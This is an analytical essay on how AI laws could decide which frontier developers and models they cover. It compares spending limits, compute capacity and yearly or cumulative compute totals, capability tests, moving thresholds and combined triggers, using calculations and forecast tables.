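In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts spending on work meant to develop or train general-purpose models, so it excludes the cost of serving users. The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration, and they also consider counting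 spending on compute alone.

Because planned spending counts, a company's duties can begin before it spends the money. A company that budgets $800 million in January and raises its budget to $1.2 billion when a new data centre opens in June would come under the law in June, however it organised its training.

The paper describes how disclosure could work but leaves open how strict the duties should be. At regular intervals, a company would report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new kind of training, so nobody would have to decide whether GPT-5.6 is a new model or a later version of GPT-5.

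The company would still have to judge which gains are substantial, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over an early warning threshold shows how hard that can be. But with regular reports, a wrong judgement only delays disclosure until the next report, whereas under a rule triggered by new or substantially modified models, the company might never report the change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a medicine once because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and a developer that keeps updating its models is more like the bank. Company-level rules can also cover dangers that no test of a model would find, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

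A company might try to avoid the limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. The paper argues that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

Regulating by company is harder when a small company has a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. At that price, a company could carry out 14 such runs in a year for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced developers would need their own rules even if dangerous capabilities had spread widely, because some risks would be new or greater at those companies. They admit that they have no very good answer for other developers. They suggest a second set of company rules if the dangerous work stays within a manageable number of firms, and heavy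 investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

They also expect a spending limit to need changing less often than a compute threshold. This is plausible, since a dollar limit doesn't become easier to reach when chips get cheaper. But spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A limit of $1 billion a year would have left Anthropic out in 2023, but in that quarter of 2026 the company spent that much about every nine days. A start-up that spent $65 million a year on compute and increased its spending at Anthropic's pace, about fourfold a year, would pass the limit in two years.

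Several American proposals also focus on companies. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, registered evaluators would periodically assess a company as well as its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The executive branch is considering the idea.

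### Counting a company's chips

A capacity rule applies to any company that can use enough computing power, whatever its plans. The 2023 executive order applied such a rule to single sites, and the Commerce Department's proposal extended it to sites joined by fast links. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this approach was appealing when new capabilities came mainly from larger pre-training runs, because regulators could find the companies behind those runs by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict what each run would produce.

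A developer can avoid a limit on individual sites by splitting a run among several of them. Ball raised the same problem with identity checks for large cloud customers in the earlier Hyperdimensional article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Splitting a run would not avoid a limit on the company's whole fleet. Such a limit would also suit phased construction, because the company would know roughly which new building would take it over the limit.

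A rule based on a company's computing capacity would have to count the chips the company uses, not the chips it owns. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A rule based on ownership would cover those five but miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to Epoch, own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies. Use is harder to count when a laboratory belongs to a larger company. Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips.

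Any limit on fleet size will also correspond poorly to a threshold on training compute. At 40% utilisation, about 32,500 H100s can train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A limit of 100,000 chips would leave out many companies that could train such a model. A limit of 32,500 would cover them, but it would also cover companies that only run other developers' models for customers.

### Adding up a year's computing

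A regulator could instead count all the computing a company did in the past 12 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestion of a limit on yearly compute spending is close to this idea, but measures it in dollars. In FLOP, a million H100s at 40% utilisation perform

10^6 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (365 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year.

That equals about 125 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for Epoch AI's median estimates of five developers' fleets at the end of 2025.

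| Developer | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Equivalent runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 217 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 197 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 148 |
| Meta's frontier lab | 996,000 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 124 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 77 |

A yearly total is therefore a reliable way to identify large developers. Even if one of these estimates were twice the true figure, the company would still be far above a limit of, say, 10^27 FLOP a year.

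One can infer very little about any particular model from the total. A company could use 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP for one enormous run, for 125 runs at the American states' threshold, or for thousands of small experiments. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 4% of what a million H100s can do in a year. Developers disclose so little that other runs may have been larger.

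A company's largest run doesn't necessarily produce its most dangerous model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that its competitors had found through experiments.

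Serving users inflates a company's total compute, and took up about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Suppose one company has a million chips and uses 80% of them to serve users, while another has 300,000 and uses them all for research. At equal utilisation, the first company's total is more than three times as high, but the second does 50% more research. The distortion is smaller if the regulator counts operations instead of chip-hours, because chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate answers. If serving runs at 10% of peak speed and research at 40%, a company that splits its chips equally between them uses only a fifth of its operations to serve users.

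The regulator could exclude inference, but outsiders cannot yet reliably distinguish it from training. There are also reasons to include it. *Beyond Training* points out that a model that uses more computation for each answer may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP if it answered in one pass. A model's failure can also do more harm when the company has hundreds of millions of users.

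A limit on total compute over a rolling period covers companies that add chips in stages, but it takes effect late. Suppose a new company starts with 50,000 H100s and adds 50,000 at the start of each later quarter. It would pass a limit of 10^27 FLOP in any 12 months nine days into the fourth quarter. An equivalent capacity limit, about 80,000 H100s, would apply from the first day of the second quarter, about six months earlier.

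A rolling total can also miss a model that a company trains slowly. If the company put 9 × 10^26 FLOP a year into one lineage for three years, it would have a model trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP without ever reaching the limit. A threshold on cumulative compute would cover this model.

### Waiting for a dangerous capability

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, work with the private sector to define frontier models. The definition would depend on capabilities relevant to the risks and would change over time. The proposed ban on superintelligence also relies on capabilities. Such rules would apply regardless of how many training stages a model went through or how many chips the developer added during training. They would cover a model made dangerous by a short stage of reinforcement learning,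 however little compute that stage used.

The main objection to capability tests is that they come too late to give warning before training. Heim and Koessler also point out several practical problems. Testers can easily miss an ability, because small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the results. Researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, and a company could choose favourable ones or train its model to do badly on them. A regulator would need much more expertise to verify the results than to check a compute figure.

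Continual training weakens the objection about timing. When a developer improves the same model in many stages, a test after one stage can still lead to precautions or a pause before the next. For a new base model, however, the first useful test may come only after most of the training, unless the developer tests checkpoints saved during training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a different problem. A company whose duties begin only when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one. One solution is to use another trigger, such as compute, spending or a date, to require testing, and then base the company's safeguards on the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable, but advise caution while experts disagree about how to recognise them.

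### How many models a fixed threshold will catch

As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many by projecting the world's total AI compute, assuming that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. The table gives the paper's median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90% ranges in brackets.

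| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method's 90% ranges for 2020–2023 contained all the actual counts. This is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because the method was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years.

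So far, actual counts are consistent with the forecast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two on its list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the figure for Claude was speculative. When developers don't publish training details, Epoch often estimates training compute from test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so any count of models near a threshold is approximate.

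Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious scenario gives about 10 models for 2027, and its aggressive scenario about 80. The two median forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, but both draw on Epoch's database of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other.

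These forecasts also understate how many releases regulators would have to follow. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. If GPT-5 and some of its six numbered successors share a base model, this method would count those models as one too. A regulator that required a report for each substantial update would receive many more reports than the forecasts suggest.

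### Letting the threshold move

A regulator could keep the number of covered models manageable by setting the threshold relative to the largest known model. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest model at the start of a three-month period and applies its rules to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new qualifying models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A threshold of about a third of the largest model's compute would reduce this to 6 to 8, and a threshold of about a thirtieth would raise it to 20 to 24.

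The range around each median is wide. In 2028, for example, the tenfold rule could cover from 7 to 35 new models. It would have covered 19 models in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, compared with medians of 9 from the same method, so the forecasts may be too low. The count for 2025 is partial. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains four models released that year that are estimated to have used at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute, and several others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch could not give a figure.

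The number of covered models stays steady because the rule drops models that it would once have included. Before Grok-3, the largest estimate on Epoch's list was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest estimate would have covered new models above 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised that threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25, would then have fallen outside the rules because of another company's release. If Grok 4 were the largest model, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25, and Kimi K3 would need roughly 80 trillion training tokens to reach it.

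Better training methods widen the gap. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If the threshold rises at the same rate and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, which is a cautious estimate, a model as capable as one at last year's threshold needs only a fifteenth of the compute at this year's threshold.

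Whether this matters depends on why the regulator cares about large models. If the main danger is unfamiliar capabilities at the frontier, it makes sense to concentrate on the newest and largest models. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that ability remains dangerous after larger models appear. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that models are safe, or that society has learned to cope with them, as a reason to raise it. They therefore think regulators should be able to correct even an automatic threshold.

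A rule could also keep a model covered once it had qualified. This would stop existing duties from lapsing, but it would not cover new models of the same size. A moving threshold makes every company's duties depend on one developer's compute figure. If that developer overstated the figure, the threshold would rise for everyone else.

The EU's AI Act already provides a basis for a moving threshold. Heim and Koessler infer from its comparison with "the most advanced" models that the Commission should update the 10^25 figure as the frontier advances, which the Commission has the power to do.

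### The defence of run-level thresholds

Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds only as an easy-to-apply first filter, but much of the criticism assumes that thresholds would be used alone. Capability tests, risk estimates and the number of users cannot serve as the first filter because none of them is available early enough. A filter that includes too many models at first is tolerable if developers can have their duties reduced by showing that their models are safe.

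Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP almost certainly missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was better at coding than many larger ones. A defender of the threshold can answer that this is a reason to add a second test, and that a company able to train such a model probably has a larger one that the threshold would catch. The spending limit that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose is also a proxy, and it would miss a start-up that paid for one very large training run.

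They also list questions that make compute hard to count, including whether to count synthetic data and failed experiments. They concede that these can be answered but doubt that lawmakers can keep the answers clear and consistent as methods change. The European Commission answered both questions in its guidelines 11 days after the paper appeared, though American states have not adopted the same rules. One question on the list, how to count compute for models that learn continuously while serving users, remains open. A count of all their training compute might have to include the compute used to run them, and the total would then no longer distinguish more capable models from more popular ones.

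Ball has accepted a limited role for compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional, he called them a reasonable proxy for the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years, but he objected to relying on them for longer. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, while a higher one misses small models that have become more capable.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned in October 2026 that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The framework behind the bill covered only companies that also had high revenue or research spending. If the bill keeps that condition, it would exclude most start-ups no matter how cheap compute became.

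### Combining the triggers

The triggers miss different things, as four invented cases illustrate.

| Case | Spending above $1 billion a year | Cumulative compute above 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer makes many small updates to a model above the threshold | Covered | Covered | Covered if someone keeps testing |
| A start-up spends $84 million on one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Covered before training | Covered after training, if a test finds it |
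| A small company makes a modest open model dangerous with a short stage of reinforcement learning | Missed | Missed | Covered after training, if a test finds it |
| A large developer fails to protect a secret training method | Covered | Covered only if the duties extend to the whole company | Missed |

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one combination, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. They see it as a possible step towards a rule based on the company alone. This combination gives the regulator a reason to look at security and internal use as well as the model, and it covers the start-up in the table. Compute is still difficult to count, but the regulator only needs to count it until the company's first qualifying model.

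Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch those that people rely on most. The EU's criteria for designating a model below its compute threshold include both capabilities and the number of users. *Article 52* lets the European Commission designate a model even if the provider never gave notice, and the provider must then wait six months and present new evidence before asking for a reassessment. This power could be used on the small company in the third case, but only if somebody noticed the danger and told the Commission.

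The effect of combining conditions depends on whether a company has to meet one or all of them. The American state laws require both high compute and high revenue for most of their duties, so a start-up with a very large model but low revenue is exempt from those duties. A law that applied when either condition was met would cover that start-up, but it would also cover high-revenue companies that use less compute. It could require only light duties of companies that met one condition, for example notice and a basic safety test, and reserve audits and regular risk reports for companies that met both.
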